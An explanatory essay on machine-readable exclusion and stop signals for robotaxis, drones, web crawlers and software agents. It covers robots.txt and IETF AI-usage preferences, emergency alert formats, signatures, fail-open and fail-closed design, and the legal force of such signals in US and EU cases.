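# Machine-readable exclusion and stop signals for autonomous vehicles, drones and software agents

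## What an exclusion signal is and what it has to say

An exclusion signal is a machine-readable instruction not to enter a place, use a resource, or start or continue an action. The issuer is the person or body that sends or publishes the signal. The addressee is the machine that should obey it, or the person or company responsible for that machine.

Several fields have developed such signals with little contact between them. The most familiar is robots.txt, a text file where a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk) should leave alone. Since July 2026, California law has let police, firefighters and dispatchers send driverless-car companies a message to keep their fleets out of an emergency area. Aviation authorities publish restricted zones as map data, which a drone's software uses to warn the pilot or, in some models, to stop the drone at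 the boundary. Stock exchanges broadcast trading halts to the programs that place orders. Companies that run AI agents (software, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own actions to carry out a task) can set a halt flag, which the ordinary program around the model checks before carrying out the next step.

### Locks, warnings, permissions and perception

An exclusion signal works only if the machine's software, or the company behind it, acts on the message. Unlike a lock, it leaves the machine able to carry on. The robots.txt standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to keep out a determined crawler needs a password or a firewall. Websites can also combine signals with blocking. *Permission Manifests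 for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites publish rules for agents and then block the agents that break them, rather than all automated visitors.

Their file also holds permissions. One of their examples forbids agents to click any element with a certain label, lets them follow links once a human has confirmed, and lets them click "Post" at most ten times an hour. A machine that works from exclusions treats anything unlisted as allowed, while one that works only from permissions treats it as forbidden.

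A warning describes a hazard and leaves the recipient to decide what to do. A human driver told "Gas leak on Mill Street", for example, can work out that they should avoid the street. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, the main technical format for public alerts, requires an issuer who describes an event to give its type, urgency, severity and certainty, but makes the code for the recommended response optional. An alert with neither that code nor an instruction in words is only a warning. The code "Avoid" or "Evacuate" brings it close to an exclusion signal, but the alert is still a recommendation rather than a command.

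In perception, a machine infers an exclusion from what it senses, without receiving any message meant for software. For example, a car's software may conclude that a lane is closed because the cameras detect a row of cones, which a road crew put there for human drivers.

### Why signs, tape and gestures are not enough

Human drivers understand such objects because they have learned over a lifetime what police tape is for and why an officer might stand in the road. Driverless cars often respond to them correctly too, but their failures are well documented. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles because some had driven into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.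 *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the last three came after a software update meant to reduce the problem, and that a road crew had marked those lanes as closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

A hand signal lasts only while the camera can see the hand, whereas a message with a stated end time stays in force when a truck blocks the view. Waymo issued a second recall over intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and then something briefly obstructed the officer. On November 6 a Waymo car came up to a traffic break on a California freeway, where patrol cars were holding traffic back while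 a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars until officers closed it.

Jonathan Morrison heads the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. In a July 2026 letter excerpted in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, he described a pattern of driverless cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), he called the failure to detect such scenes a "functional insufficiency" in the vehicles and rejected the excuse that emergencies are rare edge cases. He did not propose better messages as the solution.

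The objection is fair, because a signal covers only the hazards that somebody has reported, and a car must still recognise a fire engine that pulled up ten seconds ago. The incidents also don't prove that a message would have kept the cars out. But perception has limits that better cameras will not remove. A camera needs a line of sight, so a car may discover a closure only after it has turned into the street. Each car in a fleet also has to interpret the scene correctly on its own, whereas a single message could reach them all. And a software agent that works through websites and databases has no camera, so it cannot see physical warnings such as tape.

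Cities have begun to look for ways to communicate with robotaxis. Marketplace's *How do we keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025) describes a Seattle pilot intended to send emergency dispatch data directly to robotaxis so that they can route around emergency scenes. Andrew Glass Hastings of the Open Mobility Foundation, who oversees the pilot, said that cities had "limited tools" for telling robotaxi services what was happening on their roads.

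Human judgement is also imperfect. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, notes that the vehicle behind the car did the same, and that six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus.

### Seven things to settle

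A complete signal specifies who issues it, whom it addresses, what action it forbids or requires, which place or resource it covers, when it starts and ends, what legal force it has, and how the receiver can tell that it is genuine.

In an invented example, a digger breaks a gas main, and the fire department closes the area within 300 metres of the break from 14:00 to 16:00. The restriction has to reach a robotaxi fleet, a delivery drone already in the air, and a software agent that dispatches human couriers for a delivery firm.

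| What the signal fixes | The gas leak (invented) | Nearest field in the OASIS format |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The city fire department | Sender |
| Addressee | The robotaxi company, the drone's operator, the courier firm | Addresses, audience |
| Action | Do not enter; leave if inside. For the courier agent: assign no jobs inside, and call back couriers who are there | Response type, instruction |
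| Place or resource | A circle of 300 metres' radius around the break | Circle, with optional altitude limits |
| Start and end | 14:00 to 16:00, local time, today | Effective, expires |
| Legal force | An order to the robotaxi company; a notice to the drone's operator; a request to the courier firm | None |
| Proof of origin | The fire department's digital signature and certificate | Optional signature |

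The row on legal force has three entries because the same closure can bind different addressees differently. Issuing an order creates a duty, giving notice reports a restriction that law imposes, and making a request only asks for compliance. In the example, the fire department has power over the street, so it can issue an order there. It gives notice of an airspace restriction that the aviation authority has imposed, and it can only request that the courier firm change its assignments. The OASIS format has fields for how urgent, severe and certain a danger is, but no dedicated field for whether anyone has to obey.

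The start and end times need the same care. A car at 50 kilometres an hour crosses the full width of the circle in about 43 seconds, so a signal that arrives a minute late may miss the cars that most needed it. OASIS makes the expiry time optional, and if the issuer leaves it out, each recipient may decide when the message lapses. One robotaxi company might then send its cars back to the street after an hour, while another keeps them away until the next morning.

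The action is the hardest field to write. Marro and colleagues separate rules about resources, such as "do not click this button", from rules about actions, such as "do not impersonate an administrator". Ordinary code can check the button rule before each click, but a language model has to interpret the impersonation rule and may get it wrong. Similarly, the courier firm's software can test whether a delivery address lies inside the circle, but "do not put couriers at risk" would require judgement on every job.

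Formats in use also include administrative fields. For example, every OASIS alert has an identifier, so that the issuer can later update or cancel it, and a status code that separates real alerts from exercises and tests.

### Do not enter, leave, and stop where you are

People often use "keep out" loosely for three different commands. "Do not enter" applies to machines outside the area, "leave" applies to machines inside it, and "stop where you are" halts a machine wherever it is. The OASIS response codes "Avoid", "Evacuate" and "Shelter" make much the same distinction for people. In one scenario in the standard, an officer at an industrial fire issues a single alert telling everyone within half a mile to evacuate, people under the smoke plume to shelter in place, and media and civilian aircraft within half a mile to stay above 2,500 feet.

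California's law also separates the commands. The emergency message directs vehicles to "leave or avoid" an area, according to the text on FindLaw. A different provision requires that a remote human operator be able to immobilise a car or have it moved as an official directs.

A rail crossing shows why the choice matters. On November 17, 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the gates down and the warning lights flashing. It reversed through the gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The arm was damaged, but there is no report that a train hit the car. A lowered gate means "do not enter" to a car outside the crossing, but this car was already inside and the gate blocked its way out. A rule never to cross a lowered barrier, or a command to stop, would have kept it on the tracks.

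Stopping is still the usual fallback for a driverless car in trouble. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the "minimal risk condition", the state a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue a trip, as "a stable, stopped condition". On rail tracks, stopping can be the most dangerous option. AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Entered Phoenix Light-Rail Tracks, Prompting Passenger to Exit* describes a robotaxi that stopped on the tracks in January 2026 as a train approached, and its passenger got out. A stationary car can also endanger other people. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* describes a robotaxi that stopped in front of an ambulance after a fatal shooting in Austin and stayed there until an officer drove it out of the way.

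"Stop" is ambiguous for a drone in flight. Suppose the delivery drone in the invented example is already inside the restricted zone at 14:00, 150 metres from the broken main. "Do not enter" comes too late, and if the drone's software forbids any crossing of the boundary, the drone cannot get out. "Stop" could mean hovering over the leak until the battery runs down, landing among the firefighters, or cutting the motors and falling. "Leave" is the sensible command, provided that the way out does not cross another restricted zone.

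The courier agent runs into a similar problem inside a database. At 14:00 it starts to move jobs from couriers near the leak to couriers elsewhere, and for each job it deletes one assignment and then writes another. If a halt arrives between those two steps, the job is assigned to nobody. The agent can prevent this by putting both steps in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either completes or undoes. However, the database can't undo a text message that the agent has already sent to a courier. The issuer of a halt therefore has to specify whether the agent should finish its current piece of work, undo it, or drop it immediately. In the gas leak, dropping the work could be the worst choice, because couriers already cycling towards the circle would not be told to turn back.

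### Signatures and certificates

Anyone can type "fire department" into a sender field, so a message can carry a digital signature for the receiver to check. The issuer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the message to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches both the key and the text. If someone changes "300 metres" to "3,000 metres" in transit, the test fails, and nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes without the private key.

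The receiver still needs to know that the public key belongs to the fire department and not to a prankster. It can check this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation the receiver already trusts, that a particular key belongs to a particular body, usually until a given date. The robotaxi company then needs to trust a few certifying organisations instead of collecting a key from every fire department in the country.

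The signature and certificate together show where a message came from and that nobody has altered it. They do not show that the gas leak is real, or that the fire department has authority over that street. They also do not show that the message is current, because a copy of yesterday's closure still carries a valid signature.

Alert formats differ in whether they require a signature. OASIS makes it optional, and a receiver that cannot verify a signature must still process the alert, though it should inform the user. Barnes and Chi (2012), in *Encoding of Secure Common Alert Protocol Entities (ESCAPE)*, proposed a signed wrapper to fill a real gap in authentication, but they overstated the gap when they wrote that the format had no features to support authentication of the originator, since it allows a signature. Koga (2026), in *Wire-format Alerting for Risk Notification*, an experimental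 proposal for short alerts over unreliable networks, makes the signature mandatory.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

Designers also have to decide what a machine does when it cannot read a valid signal because the network is down, the file is missing or the signature is invalid. It can fail open, carrying on as if nothing were restricted, or fail closed, acting as if everything were. Designers of electric door locks face the same choice for power failures, because a fire exit should unlock but a bank vault should stay locked.

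Suppose a robotaxi loses its mobile connection at 13:55. If it fails open, it follows its old map into the gas. If it fails closed, it treats every street as forbidden and has to stop somewhere, and a citywide network failure would stop the entire fleet, perhaps blocking fire engines. The courier agent can fail closed with less disruption by assigning no new jobs until it can read the closure feed again, though some parcels would be late. A drone can stay on the ground if it hasn't taken off, but otherwise it has to land somewhere.

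The choice also affects security. An attacker who blocks the channel can cause machines to enter a closed area if they fail open, or can stop them without forging a message if they fail closed.

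## Requests, notices and orders: what makes a signal binding

A notice describes a duty that exists even if nobody sends the message, an order creates a duty, and a request creates none by itself. The map of restricted zones for drones is a notice, because a pilot who never downloads it still breaks the rule by flying into one. The emergency message that closes a California street to driverless cars is an order, because the street stays open to them until an official sends it. When a site owner uses robots.txt to ask crawlers to skip a photo gallery, that is a request.

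Any legal force a signal has must come from outside the signal itself, and it varies with the court and the statute. The command in a robots.txt file is "Disallow", which reads like an order, but the standard describes its rules as requests and says they are not access authorization. The IETF is drafting newer preference signals for AI training, and its *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) says that a preference is "not legally enforceable on its own".

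### United States: a request that a crawler may ignore

Ziff Davis, the publisher of IGN and Mashable, used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay off its sites. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to use such files, but reconfigured the crawler to ignore them after finding that compliance hindered OpenAI's work. One of Ziff Davis's claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

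Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on December 15, 2025. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the dismissal as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Three days later, in *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis add more detailed allegations, because the claim would fail even if they were true. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor ordinarily needs information, a process or a treatment authorised by the owner to get in. A password meets that test, but robots.txt does not, because the server still sends the page to any crawler that requests it.

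Ziff Davis answered that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, so OpenAI must have done something to get around it. Stein disagreed, reasoning that the file affects a crawler only if its builder has chosen to make it read and follow the file. In the earlier ruling, quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Stein compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

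The rulings come from one trial court and concern one statute. They do not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the pages. As Eric Goldman's blog points out, they also leave open whether ignoring robots.txt can amount to trespass or break the federal computer-access law. In applying that law, the Supreme Court has asked whether a technical "gate" was up or down, and the comparison with a lawn sign will help scrapers argue that robots.txt is not a gate. Goldman searched a legal database for cases mentioning robots.txt or robot exclusion and found only 17.

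### European Union: a reservation of rights

Copyright in Europe normally forbids copying without permission, but Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to extract information. Article 4(3) withdraws that permission for works whose owners have expressly reserved their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A valid reservation makes otherwise lawful copying an infringement, so it has the effect of an order even though a private person issues it and may word it as a request.

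Robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany only within limits. A reservation against text and data mining must come from the rights holder, who may not be the person running the website. Article 3 of the EU copyright directive also allows research organisations to mine works for scientific research regardless of any reservation.

The leading German case concerns a photographer, Robert Kneschke, and LAION, a non-profit association that built a huge dataset of links to images with their descriptions. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary prose, banned automated programs from scraping the site.

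The Hamburg Regional Court found for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested, without needing to decide, that a ban in ordinary language could count as machine-readable. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court reasoned that readability depends on the technology available when the copying took place. By 2024, language models could read terms of use.

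On December 10, 2025, the Hamburg appeal court also found for LAION, but it disagreed with the lower court about the reservation. Under the appeal court's test, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains, software must be able to interpret the reservation and automatically exclude the protected content. Ordinary prose failed that test in 2021. The wording was also a problem, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, because the terms never mentioned text and data mining, so a machine would have had to infer that they covered it. The appeal court allowed a further appeal, as heise online reported in *AI Training*, and the summary lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

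The test favours a format like robots.txt over a paragraph of legal prose, though the court was not ruling on a robots.txt file. The result also depends on the technology available at the time. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025, when models that extract meaning from prose were widely available.

Other national courts have read the same article differently. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation. A Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban in a publicly accessible web policy could be enough. Differences between the statutes may partly explain this, since the directive gives machine-readable means as an example, while German law requires them for works online. A sentence in a site's terms could therefore bind a commercial crawler in Copenhagen but be only a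 request in Hamburg, at least for copying done in 2021.

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has not yet ruled on any of this. On November 3, 2026, its adviser Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports his view that the mining exception generally covers the training of language models. But he considered the training questions hypothetical in this case, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such matters are provisional.

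For chatbots that fetch articles to answer a question, he asked instead whether the chatbot bypassed an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, and whether its answer reproduces the article's expression closely enough to replace the original. In the opinion, which does not bind the judges, he also rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly license this reuse, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

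### The AI Act and the search for a recognised list

The EU's AI Act lets a regulator act in what would otherwise be a private dispute. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations under Article 4(3), and it allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to follow robots.txt, as well as other formats that standards bodies adopt or that are widely used and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level.

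The European Commission has struggled to get that agreement. It consulted on possible formats from December 1, 2025 to January 23, 2026, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It planned to publish a list, which SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* says it would review at least every two years. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* reports strong disagreement over the seven candidate formats. De Champris (2026), writing for a technology-industry project, says in *Copyright & AI* that the dispute continued at a workshop in June 2026 and that the Commission then delayed the second workshop. He considers none of the seven formats fit for purpose and complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops.

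Groups that have little in common with that industry also find the present arrangement unworkable. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a response to a Commission consultation in October, criticizes the lack of an agreed standard and the lack of respect for existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

In late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, the largest companies that receive such requests, announced support for a simple training opt-out in robots.txt. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official status at the IETF but could become the standard in practice if those four companies honour it. A request can gain considerable force this way, but only as long as the companies keep their word or a regulator holds them to it.

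Data protection law requires developers to limit the personal data they collect whether or not a site has a robots.txt file, but the file is evidence of whether they complied. EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, suggests that developers exclude "websites which clearly oppose the scraping" as one way to avoid collecting more personal data than they need. According to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026), robots.txt counts as such opposition.

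| Area of law | Effect of a robots.txt line excluding an AI crawler | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US law on bypassing technical protection | A request; ignoring it is no bypass | One trial court's rulings, December 2025 |
| US trespass and computer-access law | Unsettled | Few cases |
| EU copyright, commercial mining | Can withdraw permission to copy, if it is a valid reservation by the rights holder | National courts differ; German case listed as pending |
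| EU copyright, scientific research | Cannot override the research exception | Hamburg appeal court applied the exception to LAION |
| EU AI Act and its code | Signatories promise to follow it | No agreed list of further formats by September |
| EU data protection | Evidence that the site opposes scraping | Draft guidelines; comments closed October 30 |

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

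Two browser signals provide something close to a natural experiment on the effect of legal force. Each is a single line that a browser sends when requesting a page, to signal that the site should limit what it does with the visitor's data. Neither signal can block the site from handling the data as before.

Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009, and the main browsers adopted it over the next few years, but most websites ignored it. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014 and Twitter in 2017, and the web standards body W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without a finished standard. From 2014, California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

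The browser signal Global Privacy Control appeared in 2020, when California law already gave residents the right to stop a business from selling their data. State regulations required businesses covered by that law to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out. The signal therefore works as an order in California, because it obliges the business to stop selling that visitor's data. The same signal is a request when it comes from someone in a state with no such law.

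California has enforced the rule. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that its website did not act on the signal. The state's privacy agency fined the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million in September 2025 for several failings, including not honoring opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million after the attorney general alleged, among other things, that it applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the customer had logged in to an account used on several devices.

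Compliance is still patchy. Hausladen, Zimmeck and colleagues crawled thousands of websites in 2023 and 2024 and found that fewer than half of those they could assess fully registered the opt-out. That rate is poor for a binding signal, but much better than Do Not Track achieved.

Besides their legal status, the two signals differed in scope and timing. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups never agreed what "track" meant in Do Not Track, and some wanted sites to stop collecting data altogether. Global Privacy Control carries a narrower demand, defined in California's statute, that sites not sell a person's data or share it for targeted advertising. By 2020 many websites had also installed software to record privacy choices, so adding another signal cost less than it would have in 2011.

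Default settings also hurt Do Not Track. Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer 10 in 2012, and advertisers argued that it no longer reflected users' choices. Defaults can't fully explain its failure, since some privacy browsers also send Global Privacy Control by default.

Do Not Track did have legal force in some places. In 2023 a Berlin court held that the signal could be a valid objection under EU data protection law, and barred LinkedIn from telling users that it would ignore the signal. By then hardly anyone was relying on it. The comparison can't separate the effect of fines from that of a clear definition, but the statute supplied both. California's disclosure rule achieved little by making companies say what they did with a signal they were free to ignore.

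### The argument for a duty to obey

The argument for making more signals binding, through a general duty to obey them, has four premises: the issuer has authority over what the signal covers; the machine could have received the signal; the burden of obeying is small compared with the harm it prevents; and the machine cannot reliably determine on its own whether to go ahead. If all four hold, the company responsible for the machine should make it obey.

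The last premise matters because the others show only that a signal is a good reason to stay out, and a machine could still weigh that reason against its reasons for going in. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons. For example, a driver who trusts the fire department's judgment about gas obeys its cordon without first estimating the chance of an explosion.

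Issuers of exclusion signals often claim more authority than they have. A website owner can exclude crawlers from photographs that belong to other people, or from works whose copyright has expired. The IETF notes that the person who states a preference may have no legal right to control how others use the content. Szpunar stresses that even a publisher that owns every article does not own the facts in them. A robots.txt file nevertheless blocks crawlers from both the facts and the prose. Conversely, some creators have rights in their work but cannot use robots.txt to signal their preferences. The law firm Garrigues observes that robots.txt needs a domain, so it does not help an illustrator whose work circulates as files through email and messaging.

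Public bodies can overreach as well. Suppose a police department declared an emergency around a lawful protest, mainly to keep out cars with cameras. Obeying the order and challenging it later is sensible if the closure lasts two hours and a record survives for a court to examine. The case for obeying first is much weaker when a website refuses access, because the refusal may stand for years without anyone reviewing it. It is better there to limit the duty to obey to what the issuer controls. For example, a server's owner can reasonably cap how often a crawler visits, whoever owns the pictures on the server.

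A machine can obey a notice only if it can find it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions. In a sample of 47.7 million accessible images with English captions, they found 1.22 million with some copyright notice. The notices were in the captions, the pictures themselves or the files' metadata, and very few images had them in more than one of these places. About 89% were in the metadata, and a crawler that read only the captions would have missed more than 90% of the images with notices. Among images from the 50 largest domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

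Watermarks were even harder to detect. On a measure that counts both missed marks and false alarms, the best of the four detectors scored about 97 out of 100 on a standard test, but none reached 55 on images from the web. The dataset also records the address of each image, not the address of the page where it appeared, so someone who follows the link will not see a warning posted on that page.

A common format is the obvious remedy, and the Hamburg test gives owners a reason to use one. The alternative is to require crawlers to recognize any refusal that the best current model could read. That would help owners who know nothing about formats, but it would make every small developer run a language model over every site's terms and bear the risk of misreading them. A duty tied to a short published list of formats seems fairer, if the list includes an option for works that have no website of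 their own.

One refusal usually has almost no effect on a crawler, but thousands can end a research project or put a new search engine out of business. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that rules on data mining always trade the AI sector's gains against those of rights holders. He thinks the EU's opt-out gives up some of the economic growth that unrestricted mining could bring, and that copyright would still protect creators against what a trained model produces. That protection is incomplete, because a creator may object to the use of a work even if no output resembles it.

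The EU exempts research instead of leaving each crawler's operator to judge whether its purpose is good enough. Creative Commons supports that approach but says uncertainty about the exemption's scope still deters public-interest work, and it wants the European Commission to broaden the exemption.

Competition is more difficult because owners do not refuse everyone equally. A publisher that relies on search traffic loses nothing by excluding a start-up's crawler but may be unwilling to exclude Google's. If every crawler obeys, the incumbent keeps access that the newcomer loses. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to giving robots.txt legal weight in data protection, though Zyte has an obvious interest because it sells scraping services.

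In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that publishers can effectively refuse Google. He writes that Szpunar's opinion assumes they can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission has been asking publishers about Google's opt-out from AI search, with answers due by August 28, 2026. Letting newcomers ignore refusals would not fix this problem. A rule requiring dominant companies to offer separate choices for search and AI would address it more directly.

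A machine should depart from an exclusion or stop signal only under narrow exceptions written in advance, with a human to contact when none fits. Exceptions are needed because rigid obedience can do harm. A robotaxi carrying a passenger in cardiac arrest might have good reason to cross the edge of a closed area on the way to hospital, and the car stranded on the San Diego trolley tracks got clear only by reversing through a lowered gate. Machines are getting better at judging, but they should not decide afresh at every boundary whether to obey, because they often lack the necessary information. A car cannot tell from its cameras that there is gas in the street, however well it reasons. The company that writes the software is also a poor judge of its own exceptions, because it gains from every trip completed and every page collected.

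This premise gives crawlers little reason to obey a website's signals. A refusal to let a crawler copy photographs is usually the owner's decision, and there is no hidden hazard for the crawler to misjudge. A better model would have no greater right to the photographs. The case for obeying robots.txt therefore depends heavily on the issuer's authority, which nothing in the file proves.

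## Exclusion files on websites: robots.txt and its successors

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were swamping small web servers with requests. His first version had one kind of rule, "Disallow", which meant that crawlers should not fetch any address starting with the text that followed it. Crawler builders later added "Allow" rules and wildcards but did not all interpret them the same way. In September 2022 the IETF published a formal standard, RFC 9309, which Koster wrote with three people from Google.

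A site owner puts the file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, so that a crawler can find it without searching. The file covers only that host. If the owner also keeps pictures at images.example.com, a second file is needed there.

### How a crawler reads the file

The file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more "User-agent" lines that name crawlers, followed by the rules for those crawlers. A crawler looks for a group with its own name, and turns to the group marked with an asterisk only if it finds none. An invented local newspaper might publish this file:

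```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

| Crawler | Page it wants | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OtherBot | /archive/1998/flood.html | Disallow: /archive/ | Do not fetch |
| OtherBot | /archive/free/map.html | Disallow: /archive/ and Allow: /archive/free/ | Fetch |
| ExampleBot | /photos/flood.jpg | Disallow: /photos/ | Do not fetch |
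| ExampleBot | /archive/1998/flood.html | None | Fetch |

Two rules match OtherBot's request for the map. The rule for "/archive/free/" applies because its path is longer, at 14 characters, than "/archive/", at nine. The order of the lines does not matter. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equally long, the crawler may fetch the page.

The newspaper probably did not want ExampleBot to be able to fetch the whole archive. ExampleBot can do so because it has its own group and therefore ignores the general one. To prevent this, the newspaper has to repeat the archive rules in ExampleBot's group.

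### What robots.txt cannot express

Robots.txt covers whether a crawler may fetch a page, but it has no field for what the crawler's owner may do with the page afterwards. That mattered less when most crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent readers back. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) cite mid-2025 figures from the network company Cloudflare. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was about 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and about 73,000 to one for Anthropic's.

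Site owners get around the gap by using crawler names as a stand-in for purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot to collect pages for ChatGPT's search. A Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), shows how a site can disallow GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. This works only with companies that use separate crawlers for separate purposes, and site owners have to keep adding names as new crawlers appear.

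Robots.txt is also of little use to a site that deals with agents. An airline may let an agent check seat availability but want a human to approve the payment. In robots.txt, the airline can disallow the payment address, but it cannot attach a condition such as human approval.

The standard also does not include a limit on crawling speed. Some site owners add a "Crawl-delay" line giving the number of seconds to wait between requests, but Marro and colleagues note that crawlers do not always support it.

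The file is also a poor way to send an urgent message. Suppose the newspaper's server starts to fail at noon, and the owner adds a rule disallowing all crawlers. A crawler can keep its old copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so it may not read the new rule until noon the next day. The rule also doesn't expire, so if the owner forgets to delete it, the newspaper may drop out of search results. An owner who needs to stop crawlers quickly is better off having the server refuse their requests.

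### The IETF's preference lines

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group to fill the first of these gaps, the lack of a way to specify purpose. One of the group's two main drafts is a vocabulary of the uses that an owner can allow or refuse, and the other sets out how to attach those choices to a page.

The August 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories. "Train-ai" means using a work to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" means using it in an application whose main purpose is to select works and direct people to them. Search results must link to the original, and any excerpts must help users judge whether the result is relevant. Summaries do not count as search.

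For each category, an owner can write "y" to allow the use or "n" to refuse it. If the owner writes neither, the preference is "unknown", and under the draft each AI company that receives it chooses whether to treat the use as allowed (fail open) or refused (fail closed).

The attachment draft, Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, adds a new kind of line to robots.txt. The newspaper could extend its general group like this:

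```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /archive/free/ train-ai=y
```

OtherBot checks the Allow and Disallow rules to see whether it may fetch a page, then the Content-Usage rules to see what OtherBot's owner may do with it. It can fetch today's front page but should not pass it on for training. It can fetch the free part of the archive and pass it on for training, because the longer path also takes precedence in the Content-Usage rules. The rest of the archive has no usage preference, since OtherBot should not fetch it at all. ExampleBot still reads only its own group, which has no Content-Usage line, so the newspaper's preference on training is unknown for ExampleBot.

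The server can also send the preference with the page itself, in a header, which is a line of information that precedes the content:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A header suits a site where different people own different pictures, because each file can carry its own preference. Both methods work only when a machine fetches the work over the web. Illyes and Thomson leave email, and preferences embedded in the work itself, to other specifications.

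A crawler may find permission ("y") in the header and a refusal ("n") in robots.txt. Unless the parties have another way to settle the conflict, any refusal takes precedence. If there is no refusal, any permission applies, and if there is neither, the preference is unknown. The tie rule for Allow and Disallow is the reverse, with Allow taking precedence. An owner therefore cannot refuse training across a whole site in robots.txt and then exempt one page with a header. The exemption has to go into robots.txt as a longer path. A separate agreement, such as a licence that a newspaper sells to an AI company, would normally override the refusal.

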